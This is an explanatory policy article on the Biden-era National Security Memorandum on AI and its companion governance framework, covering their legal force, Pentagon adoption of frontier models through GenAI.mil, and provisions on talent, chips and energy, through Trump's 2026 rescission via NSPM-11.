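# The 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and Its Governance Framework

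## What the memorandum was and how it bound agencies

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a presidential order on how US defence, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies should develop, buy and use artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. Its public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), directed those agencies to adopt the most capable AI models available, assigned them tasks meant to keep the American AI industry ahead of foreign rivals, and required safeguards on the government's own use. Most of the detail on safeguards was in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned some uses of AI and set conditions on others. Neither document is in force in December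 2026, because President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through his directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### The legal nature of the order

A national security memorandum is one kind of presidential directive. Presidents use these directives to set national policy goals and mobilise the government behind them, according to *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights* (2021) by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks government secrecy. The directives do not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Their name changes with the president. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Biden chose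 "National Security Memoranda" in February 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"* (2021). Trump's "National Security Presidential Memoranda" are the same kind of instrument, so Biden's NSM-25 and Trump's NSPM-11 have equal legal rank.

A national security memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order. Randolph Moss, acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, explained why in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), written in response to a question from the White House Counsel. Moss wrote that a directive's effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not the heading on the paper. He cited a 1945 opinion in which government lawyers had treated a letter from President Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law. Moss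 also concluded that a directive stays in force after its author leaves office until a president acts again, unless its text provides otherwise. NSM-25, for example, bound agencies for the last three months of Biden's term and then for more than sixteen months of Trump's.

The Constitution has no clause on presidential directives. The Congressional Research Service traces the power to issue them to a general acceptance, going back to George Washington, that a president needs it to manage the executive branch. If a directive relies on a statute, Congress can revoke the directive, amend the statute or withhold money, but it may be unable to repeal a directive that relies on the president's own constitutional powers. Congress can also write a directive's substance into law, which stops later presidents from undoing it alone. Biden could issue NSM-25, and Trump could withdraw it, without a vote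 in Congress.

Under section 8, the memorandum created no right that any party could enforce in court against the United States, its agencies, its officers or anyone else. A footnote in the White House framework repeats this disclaimer. If an agency had wrongly classified someone as a terrorist threat using an AI system it had never tested, that person might have had a claim under the Constitution or a statute, but could not have sued for breach of the memorandum. The clause is standard, and NSPM-11 has it too.

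Compliance therefore depended on the chain of command. The White House set deadlines for most tasks, counted from the date of signature. Heads of departments had 180 days to issue or update AI guidance for the bodies under them, and had to show it to the National Security Adviser first. Seven organisations, including the Pentagon, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had to report to the President in detail on their work within 270 days and then every year for at least five years, but the memorandum lasted a little over nineteen months. It provided no money. Section 8 made every task subject to the funds that Congress had appropriated, and did not change agencies' existing legal powers.

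### From Executive Order 14110 to three documents

Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, called for the memorandum. Section 4.8 gave the National Security Adviser and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy 270 days to run an interagency process and send the President a proposed memorandum. That period ended on 26 July 2024, ninety days before Biden signed the memorandum. Because the deadline applied only to the proposal, the gap doesn't prove that the drafters were late.

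Section 4.8 required the memorandum to govern AI used in national security systems or for military and intelligence purposes. The memorandum had to guide agencies on continued adoption of AI, with "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices" for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to direct further work against hostile use of AI by foreign actors. The finished memorandum went beyond these requirements to cover visas, power lines and chip manufacture, which Section 4.8 does not mention.

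Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, places the memorandum in a series of actions under Executive Order 14110, alongside the rules for civilian agencies that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued in March 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The memorandum was a separate presidential act, so it remained in effect until Trump rescinded it by name seventeen months later.

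Biden's answer to section 4.8 came in three parts:

- The memorandum proper held the policy, the tasks, the deadlines and the definitions. It also listed the minimum contents of the framework.
- The framework, which was public as well, held the working rules: the banned uses, the uses that needed safeguards, and what those safeguards were.
- A classified annex dealt with "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

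At least part of the response to section 4.8's requirement about foreign actors was therefore not public. The annual reports to the President also had to cover the tasks in the annex. The Congressional Research Service notes that many national security directives stay classified for years or decades after the administration that wrote them leaves office. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due within 90 days.

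### The three objectives

Section 2 of the memorandum set three objectives for the whole government, and each had a later section largely to itself.

The memorandum's first objective was to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The White House held that the government had to protect and strengthen American AI companies by keeping the country the most attractive destination for foreign talent and the home of the most sophisticated computing facilities. The objective also covered safety guidance for developers and tests of the risks their systems might pose.

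The second was to use powerful AI for national security, "with appropriate safeguards". Section 1 of the memorandum argued that recent advances had come mostly from outside government, and that general-purpose models might replace many of the single-purpose tools agencies had built for themselves. It warned that the United States risked losing ground to its competitors if agencies did not change how they worked.

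The third objective was to build "a stable and responsible framework" for governing AI internationally, together with allies and partners. Unusually, the memorandum would measure American success by leadership in "effective global norms" and in institutions rooted in international law, as well as by the pre-eminence of American technology.

### International governance and work with allies

The memorandum's section on international governance assigned only one task, while the section on domestic AI capabilities assigned dozens. The State Department had 120 days to produce a strategy for advancing international norms on AI, working with the Pentagon, the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, the US mission to the United Nations and the Agency for International Development. The strategy had to cover relations with allies, offer guidance on dealing with competitors, and set out an approach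 to the United Nations, the G7 group of large democracies and technical organisations. The deadline was 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office.

The White House wanted the norms to match, as closely as possible, US domestic rules, the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and a UN General Assembly resolution. For military matters, the reference point was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

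The Declaration is a voluntary statement of good practice that the United States unveiled in February 2023. States that endorse it accept that they should be accountable for military AI, including by using it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". They also accept that they should weigh risks against benefits, reduce unintended bias and accidents, and take suitable measures at each stage of a system's life. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists these commitments and includes a legal commentary. Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries joined the United States in November 2023, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Later that month, Vergun (2023) put the number of endorsing states at 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI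 measures for global militaries*.

The 2024 documents turned the Declaration, which no other state could enforce, into an order to American officials. Under the White House framework, military uses of AI "shall adhere" to the Declaration's principles and measures. The memorandum also copied the Declaration's phrase about a responsible human chain of command word for word. The requirement to follow the Declaration ended in June 2026. NSPM-11 does not mention the Declaration, so it neither renews that requirement nor withdraws the American endorsement.

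The memorandum covered joint development with allies under its second objective. Biden declared that the government "must invest in" building and deploying AI with selected allies and partners, but the memorandum only required the Pentagon to study, within 150 days, whether this was feasible. The study had to include potential partner countries and forums for approaching them, concepts for joint projects, ways to test jointly built systems at the right level of classification, and existing agreements that could serve as a base. This plan was in tension with the first objective, under which agencies were to guard the inner workings of American models against foreign states. The White House recognised part of the problem and asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to look at barriers to sharing models with allies when they revised their policies.

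Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, keeps a State Department strategy but changes its purpose. The Director of National Intelligence collects and analyses information on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness, and the State Department plans how to engage allies against those threats and share the findings. These instructions set no deadline and do not mention international norms or the United Nations. They list foreign "AI governance and policies" among the possible threats to study.

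Diplomats have continued to discuss military AI, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions as a new forum for norms on it. In November 2026, the United States opposed legally binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons and backed voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). That position has some continuity with the Declaration, which was also voluntary.

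### Basic definitions

Four terms fixed the reach of the 2024 rules.

A *national security system* is a government information system used for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or classified work. The framework took this definition from a federal statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), and applied to AI that was part of such a system.

The *Intelligence Community* is the group of 18 US intelligence organisations that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. It includes the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency.

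A *covered agency* was any agency in the Intelligence Community, or any other federal agency when it used AI as a component of a national security system. The Treasury or the Department of Commerce could therefore be a covered agency for one project but not another. The definition excluded the Executive Office of the President, so the President's staff were exempt. NSPM-11 uses a looser term, the "national security enterprise", which also includes agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role".

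The memorandum defined a *frontier AI model* as a general-purpose AI system near the best performance of its day, as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. It set no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a model that qualified in October 2024 would stop qualifying as better ones appeared, without any amendment to the text. NSPM-11 also calls for "frontier models" but does not define them.

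The White House relied on Executive Order 14110 for the definitions of other terms. After that order was revoked in January 2025, agencies were still working under a memorandum that depended on it for some definitions.

### How officials could amend the framework

Only a president could change the memorandum, but the framework was easier to revise. The National Security Council coordinates security policy among departments for the White House, and its Deputies Committee was responsible for approving and updating the framework. The committee generally brings together the departments' second-ranking officials and sits below a committee of their chiefs (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The drafters wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and they told the committee to review the framework periodically. The drawback of this flexibility was that even the list of banned uses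 could change without the President's signature.

The memorandum limited changes to the framework by setting minimum contents for it "and any successor document", including guidance on prohibited uses, safeguards for high-impact uses, and a Chief AI Officer in each covered agency. The deputies could rewrite the list of prohibitions, but they could not eliminate it unless a president first amended the memorandum. Department heads could only add categories for their own organisations.

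The procedure came from NSM-2, a Biden directive of February 2021 that Trump revoked on his first day back in office through the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). The framework refers only to the NSM-2 process, but the memorandum includes the words "or any successor process". Since Trump also kept the Deputies Committee, a route to amendment remained open. Under his rules, the committee's regular voting members included the deputy heads of State, the Treasury, the Pentagon, Justice and Energy. The deputy heads of national intelligence and the CIA attended as advisers without a vote, although the framework governed their agencies' use of AI. NSPM-11 moved the writing of the rules to the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB, with 90 days to issue a new policy.

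## The order to adopt frontier AI

The White House wanted defence and intelligence agencies to use frontier AI models soon after companies released them. Section 1 of the memorandum gave the reasons, and section 4.1 ordered changes to contracting, security approval, hiring and the sharing of models between agencies. These orders lapsed on 5 June 2026, and NSPM-11's adoption orders are in force as of December 2026.

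### The case for adoption

The argument in section 1 runs as follows:

1. AI matters to national security, and will matter more as it improves.
2. Most of the progress happens in private companies.
3. Rival states are trying to overtake the United States.
4. The government will therefore lose ground if it is slow to use what American companies build.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Adviser, made this case to officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington on the day of the memorandum's release. Sullivan (2024) said that American companies led the world in frontier AI, but that a competitor with weaker models could still gain the advantage by deploying them faster. He warned that the United States could have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field".

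Sullivan's main example of AI's power came from biology. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, largely by hand, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had released predictions for hundreds of millions. He said AI was already changing logistics, the detection of software weaknesses and intelligence analysis within the security agencies. He admitted that experts disagreed about what would come next. Some expected capabilities to grow exponentially, while others expected a plateau and thought that applying existing AI would matter most. Adoption makes sense on either forecast, but a long contract for a single model is a poor purchase if models improve every few months.

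The claim about private companies has the strongest support. Sullivan contrasted AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money and research had come first. The Pentagon's later experience fits his account. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that staff had relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere before they got commercial ones. If agencies can't build the best models, they have to buy them, so their purchasing rules affect how fast they adopt AI.

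The public evidence is weaker on how fast rivals are moving. In section 3.1 the White House wrote that competitors had made AI a top priority and might soon outspend American developers who lacked government support. It gave no figures and never named China, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, nevertheless saw competition with China as part of the motive. Sullivan did name China, saying its science and technology budget was growing by 10 per cent a year. But a country can spend heavily on research and still be slow to give its army useful AI. Officials may have had better evidence in the classified annex.

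### Haste, reliability and clear rules

Even if the premises are right, fast adoption helps only if the systems work. Section 4.2 of the memorandum lists several ways they might fail. A model can perform badly on tasks outside its training. Operators may not understand its limits, or may trust its output too readily (automation bias). A model trained on classified data can reveal that data on a network where it does not belong, and foreign states can try to corrupt a model or extract secrets from it. An agency that installs a tool before checking for these problems could be worse off than a slower rival.

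Sullivan replied that safeguards would make adoption faster. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, meaning that officials who doubt a system's safety are slower to experiment with it. He compared rules for AI to early railway safety standards, which he credited with letting trains run faster. CSIS adds that staff in a large bureaucracy may avoid a new tool because they fear hurting their careers by breaking a regulation they have never heard of, and that clear guidance on banned uses and approval procedures removes some of that fear.

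Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave this reply some support in June 2026. He said that before the Pentagon launched its own AI service, GenAI.mil, staff did not know where to find AI tools and "the rules were unclear", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By his count, the number of users then rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. But the Pentagon gave people a ready-made tool as well as clearer rules, so the increase doesn't show how much the rules contributed. Michael mostly emphasized putting the tool in front of people who already used AI at home.

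Clear rules can still slow adoption. Sullivan told his audience that an AI application might look fundamentally different within six weeks. An agency may have to test each new version again, which it would not have to do for a stretch of railway. The Pentagon's adoption of ChatGPT shows the delay. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced a partnership with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in February 2026. In June the company expected the product to arrive in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. That testing covered only unclassified work.

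### The levers in section 4.1

CSIS credits the White House with choosing the right areas for reform, including hiring, contracting and cybersecurity policy. It also notes that agencies had long known about the barriers in these areas and had struggled to remove them.

Companies without experienced contracting teams found it hard to compete for government work, and many AI companies had done little of it. Purchasing was also slow. According to Federal News Network's *Sweeping AI memo directs potential acquisition changes*, Sullivan contrasted the long lead time for a missile or a warship with software that might change every month, and called for "dramatically reimagining" how the government buys and tests technology.

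The White House gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days, until 23 November 2024, to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had to send written recommendations within 210 days, by 22 May 2025, to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the government's main purchasing rulebook. It had to look for ways to speed up purchases, simplify the process for newcomers, give more weight to technical capability when comparing bids, and let agencies share what they bought. It also had to propose objective measures of safety and security.

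This measure was modest compared with its goal. The council only had to "consider" proposing amendments to the regulations, so the regulations could have stayed unchanged even if everyone met their deadlines.

**Approval for classified systems.** Before an AI tool can run on a national security system, officials must examine its security and formally accept the remaining risk, a step known as accreditation. Michael explained that secret and top-secret work needs a specialised cloud with no connection to other systems. Even without that requirement, one earlier Pentagon effort needed about 12 months to move from trial to use, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*.

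The White House told each agency to take "all steps appropriate" to speed up approval, but set no deadline or target time. A related order gave the director of the National Security Agency, who oversees the security of these systems across government, 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI. Another required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their legal and privacy policies, including those on models trained on Americans' personal information, and the Justice Department to write guidance on the constitutional questions AI raised for intelligence agencies. This second order came closest to addressing the uncertainty Sullivan had described, because it required officials to settle legal questions that a cautious manager might treat as a reason to wait.

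The White House acknowledged a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent" in government. It told the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, and the intelligence agencies, to revise their hiring policies, identify financial, organisational and security hurdles, and use faster clearance procedures where appropriate. The agencies also had to consider offering scholarships in return for government service, and had 120 days to find training for existing staff. The memorandum included specialists in ethics and governance, as well as engineers, among the people agencies needed. Separate visa provisions dealt with talent for private industry.

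A new committee of senior AI officials had until 22 January 2025 to write common hiring procedures. It also had to send a representative to a talent task force set up under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked two days before the deadline.

Sullivan noted that general-purpose models cost much more to train and run than the agencies' single-purpose tools, so the White House wanted agencies to share models and computers. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to write guidance for joint research and purchasing, with controls on sensitive data. They also had to develop a way to warn other agencies when a contractor's AI system proved unsafe. Such warnings matter more when agencies share a model, because a fault in it can affect all of them.

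The memorandum called for a coordination group of Chief AI Officers from eleven agencies to be set up by 8 December 2024. The group was to try to align the agencies' rules on buying, accrediting and using AI. It had to report to the National Security Adviser on shared systems within a year, and then annually for at least five years.

### What the Pentagon adopted

The Pentagon created its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell on 11 December 2024, seven weeks after the memorandum. The cell had an initial $100 million to speed up the delivery of new AI across the department. According to Federal News Network, about $35 million went to four pilot projects with frontier AI, two for warfighting and two for management. Staff would run the pilots in 90-day increments, much shorter than the earlier 12-month cycle. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that Radha Plumb, then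 the Pentagon's AI chief, said the cell would carry out the recommendations of Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group on generative AI that was closing down.

Contracts with frontier AI companies followed in 2025. In June OpenAI won the first, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for office work and frontline operations, according to Breaking Defense (2025). OpenAI stressed cyber defence and administrative uses such as health care for service members, and said that every use had to comply with its own policies. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps with some independence.

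The ceilings, which limit what the Pentagon can spend, add up to $800 million. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1 per cent of that company's maximum. HigherGov, a service that compiles contract data, shows the agreement extended to June 2027 with a potential value still just below $2 million. Such records can be incomplete, so OpenAI may have received more, but the headline sums are still a poor guide to how much AI the Pentagon bought.

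GenAI.mil reached far more people. The Pentagon launched it on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and opened it to military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Its tools may handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Early users had mixed reactions, but all five armed services in the department later chose GenAI.mil as their preferred system, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on the same day, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Anthropic, the other company with a 2025 award, got into a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

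Much of the work on GenAI.mil is ordinary office work. Michael's examples were a job description and a draft report to Congress that took five hours instead of 200. He distinguished these uses from combat. The military reportedly used other AI tools extensively in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Michael said people still chose the targets there without AI, but AI could help decide when to strike them.

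### How many people use it

Officials have published rising user totals for GenAI.mil, but have not always counted the same thing. The Pentagon reported more than one million unique users after two months and 1.2 million in April 2026. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", while CDAO reported that more than 1.6 million had ever used GenAI.mil.

Mazol gave a more careful breakdown on 22 September, saying that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Michael's daily figure was therefore probably a count of everyone who had tried the service. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for the whole life of the platform. The arrival of ChatGPT may have brought in people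 whom Mazol's figure missed, or the two officials may have used different definitions. On Mazol's numbers, more than half of the workforce has tried GenAI.mil and about one in six uses generative AI most days.

None of these counts measures whether the work improved. CDAO says the service has cut many tasks from months to days but gives no measurements. Training has lagged behind use. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training, roughly one for every thirty users, and that there was still a waiting list. He pointed to written policies and "guardrails", but the shortage of training lends some support to the worry about operators who do not know a tool's limits.

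The memorandum required the intelligence agencies to report to the President but did not require them to publish totals. The CIA, the National Security Agency and two other agencies had to describe their work in appendices to the Director of National Intelligence's report. Some of the Pentagon's programmes also serve intelligence work. The July 2025 awards covered intelligence systems, and the Pentagon was adding AI models to Maven Smart System, its platform for combining intelligence and planning operations. Harper reported in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel used Maven. Mazol described a plan to put frontier models on the Pentagon's secret network and on JWICS, the top-secret network that intelligence agencies use.

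### How much credit the memorandum deserves

The Pentagon founded the cell, signed the contracts and launched GenAI.mil while the memorandum was in force, and all three served its aims, but officials gave other reasons for them. Plumb traced the cell to Task Force Lima, and some of the cell's money came from fiscal year 2024, which ended before Biden signed the memorandum. CDAO made the July 2025 awards under its existing purchasing powers, without waiting for the new regulations that the working group was meant to prompt. According to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction agreement", a type of deal already exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon attributed GenAI.mil to Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

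Timing also limits how much credit the memorandum can claim for adoption. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that most of its deadlines fell after Biden left office, so his successor's officials decided how far to pursue them. Mazol dated the figure of 80,000 users to the beginning of Trump's second term, in January 2025, while Michael gave the same figure for December 2025. If both were right, the number of users hardly grew during most of the memorandum's first year, and rose quickly only when the Pentagon offered one service to everybody.

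The strongest link between the memorandum and GenAI.mil is the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which Biden's officials created and which drove the launch of GenAI.mil a year later under Trump. The memorandum may have helped the cell by making AI adoption a presidential priority, but the Pentagon was already moving toward adoption. Its staff were also quickly taking up commercial AI at home, which would have created pressure for a tool at work even without a White House order.

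NSPM-11, issued by Trump's White House, is harsher, blaming slow adoption on "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It gives no figures, and most of the slow period in the Pentagon's own numbers fell in Trump's first year back in office. NSPM-11 gave agencies until 3 October 2026 to update their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the newest models from several companies. Biden had assigned much the same problem to the working group.

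Computing power has since become a more pressing limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that "we don't have the capacity" for AI in everything, and wanted staff to use models no larger than a task required. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, about 150 times the ceiling on each 2025 contract.

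## AI companies, chips, energy and talent as national security assets

Section 3 of the memorandum covered the American AI industry, which agencies depended on for frontier AI. The White House argued that the American lead in AI would be at risk without a concerted public effort, and it named skilled people and computing power among the key drivers of progress. Section 3.1 was about helping the industry grow, and section 3.2 was about protecting it from foreign states.

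The argument is that security agencies depend on a handful of companies for the best models, and those companies depend on scarce inputs. A rival could outbid them for the inputs or steal the models. On this view, visa delays and missing power lines are defence problems. The White House expected staying ahead to give agencies useful tools, support economic growth, and reduce the risk of "strategic surprise", in which a rival fields a capability that nobody had prepared for.

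Section 3 lapsed with the rest of the memorandum on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 has provisions on computing and security but none on visas, permits or private investment. Policy on those subjects now comes mostly from other orders Trump has signed since 2025.

### Skilled immigrants

Biden made helping noncitizens with advanced AI skills enter and work in the United States lawfully a national security priority. The State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had to use "all available legal authorities" to bring such people in quickly after vetting them. The National Security Adviser had until 22 January 2025 to gather agencies and look for ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies. One option was to narrow the criteria that trigger an extra security review in Washington. The memorandum could not raise visa caps, because Congress sets them.

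The White House also ordered a study of the AI talent market, due in April 2025. Biden's Council of Economic Advisers published one that January, the *AI Talent Report* (2025). The *AI Talent Report* found that noncitizens earned 59 per cent of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, against about 20 per cent in other subjects, though its summary gives a lower figure, "nearly half". The AI-relevant category includes subjects as broad as mechanical engineering and pure mathematics, and only 205 of the doctorates were in artificial intelligence itself.

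Immigration rules seem to have driven some noncitizens with AI doctorates out of the country. Over half of those who had left said immigration problems were relevant to their decision. About 60 per cent of those in the United States reported such problems, compared with 12 per cent of their counterparts elsewhere. But the council also estimated that arrivals of researchers trained abroad roughly balanced departures. Its figures are better evidence that the industry depends on foreigners than that the country was losing more of them than it gained.

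Trump, by contrast, made it more expensive to hire skilled workers from abroad while the memorandum was still in force. On 19 September 2025 he issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with certain new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers sponsor for specialised workers. Technology companies are the biggest users of these visas, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). The fee applied to people whose approval would go through a consulate abroad, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so it probably affected overseas recruits more than foreign students already in the country. It was about half the average base salary of an AI engineer, which the Council of Economic Advisers put at $204,000 in 2024. Leading AI companies can afford the fee more easily than start-ups can.

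Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. They argued that the president had exceeded his authority and intruded on Congress's power to tax, according to CUPA-HR's *Appeals Court Keeps H-1B Fee Blocked During Ongoing Appeals Process*. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for the states in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. On 24 July, an appeals court refused to revive the fee while the government appealed.

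In September 2026 Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee to 21 September 2027 and ordered closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreign workers (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The fee was still blocked in court when he renewed it (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). Homeland Security has also proposed charging $103,265 through an ordinary regulation (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). Other federal courts have disagreed about the original fee, so the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. Whatever it decides, Trump has reversed Biden's immigration priority more plainly than any other part of section 3.

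### Chips and computing power

The White House wanted the United States to keep developing the best AI chips and building the most advanced computing centres. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies had to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated computing facilities. The Department of Energy had until 22 April 2025 to start a pilot project on federated AI, which uses computers and data spread across several sites. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, interpreted this project as a way to improve cyber operations, although the memorandum mentions only training and running large models.

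The memorandum offered no new money for chip factories. In a statement the White House released with the memorandum, Lael Brainard, director of Biden's National Economic Council, said the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was drawing investment in the most advanced chip plants to the United States, close to chip designers and their customers.

Training a single frontier model can cost more than $100 million, which few universities could pay. The National Science Foundation was already running a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares computing time, data and other resources with people who would otherwise lack them. The memorandum directed the foundation to use the pilot and any successor to provide these resources to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, including trusted collaborators abroad.

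Both parties support this aim. According to a hearing paper by the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 agrees with a bipartisan House task force on widening researchers' access to computing. NSPM-11 doesn't mention NAIRR, but the foundation was running the pilot before October 2024 and did not need the memorandum to continue it.

Trump's policy on the government's own computers is close to Biden's and somewhat more specific. NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September 2026 to draw up a roadmap for computing across the security agencies, which should include high-security AI facilities and a test range. The Department of Energy must also develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science. Both presidents gave the department and its laboratories a leading role.

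### Electricity, permits and local opposition

Sullivan said that the country risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS compared this with total US generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts and estimated that AI might use up to a quarter of the country's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Council of Economic Advisers cites, projected a smaller share, with data centres of all kinds using between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028, up from 4.4 per cent in 2023. Even the lower figure would require a lot of construction.

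The memorandum directed the White House Chief of Staff to "coordinate efforts to streamline permitting, approvals, and incentives" for data centres, clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre-optic links. CSIS took the choice of such a senior official as a sign that the work was a political priority, but read the word "coordinate" as acknowledging that the White House had limited power over it. Congress controls the money, and state and local governments control many of the approvals.

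Biden used the powers he did have on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. His Executive Order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), cited the memorandum and offered federal land for frontier data centres. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy each had to look for at least three sites by the end of February, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027. Companies would get a place to build, under conditions that the departments were to write into their leases:

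- They had to obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, so a solar farm's surplus at noon would not excuse coal power at midnight.
- They had to bear the costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the market value of the land.
- They had to meet security standards, accept limits on risky foreign capital, and work with the AI Safety Institute on assessing their models.
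- They had to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms on equal terms.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025. His replacement order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), keeps the offer of federal land and the aim of faster permits but drops the conditions on clean power and on who pays. Its list of covered power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal but does not name wind or solar. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes the "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" in Biden's order.

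Those requirements had been part of the answer to the objection that a national security label would let companies pass environmental damage and higher bills on to everyone else. Brainard had promised to meet the demand "while keeping residential electricity costs low and meeting our climate goals". Trump revoked Biden's conditions before any data centre could have opened under them, so it is unknown whether they would have achieved this. They would also have applied only on federal sites, so developers might have avoided them by building on private land.

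No president can remove local opposition to data centres by order. In its January 2025 order, the White House tried to avoid such opposition by telling departments to favour, where feasible, sites near communities that wanted to host data centres, and to judge applicants partly on how well they had analysed the strain on their neighbours. Trump's order has no such preference. It speeds up federal reviews but cannot override a town that refuses a building permit.

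### Public investment

The memorandum required the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to invest in strategic AI technologies, at home and abroad, and to encourage private investors to do the same. It also required them to assess whether they needed new powers. Investing abroad was sensitive. According to CSIS, some national security leaders had criticised an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on AI data centres, asking why Washington would help a strategic technology spread.

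The memorandum required the National Economic Council to coordinate an assessment of where the American AI industry's advantage came from and what threatened it. It suggested covering chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and the electricity it requires, and institutions large enough to develop frontier models. The assessment was due by 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term.

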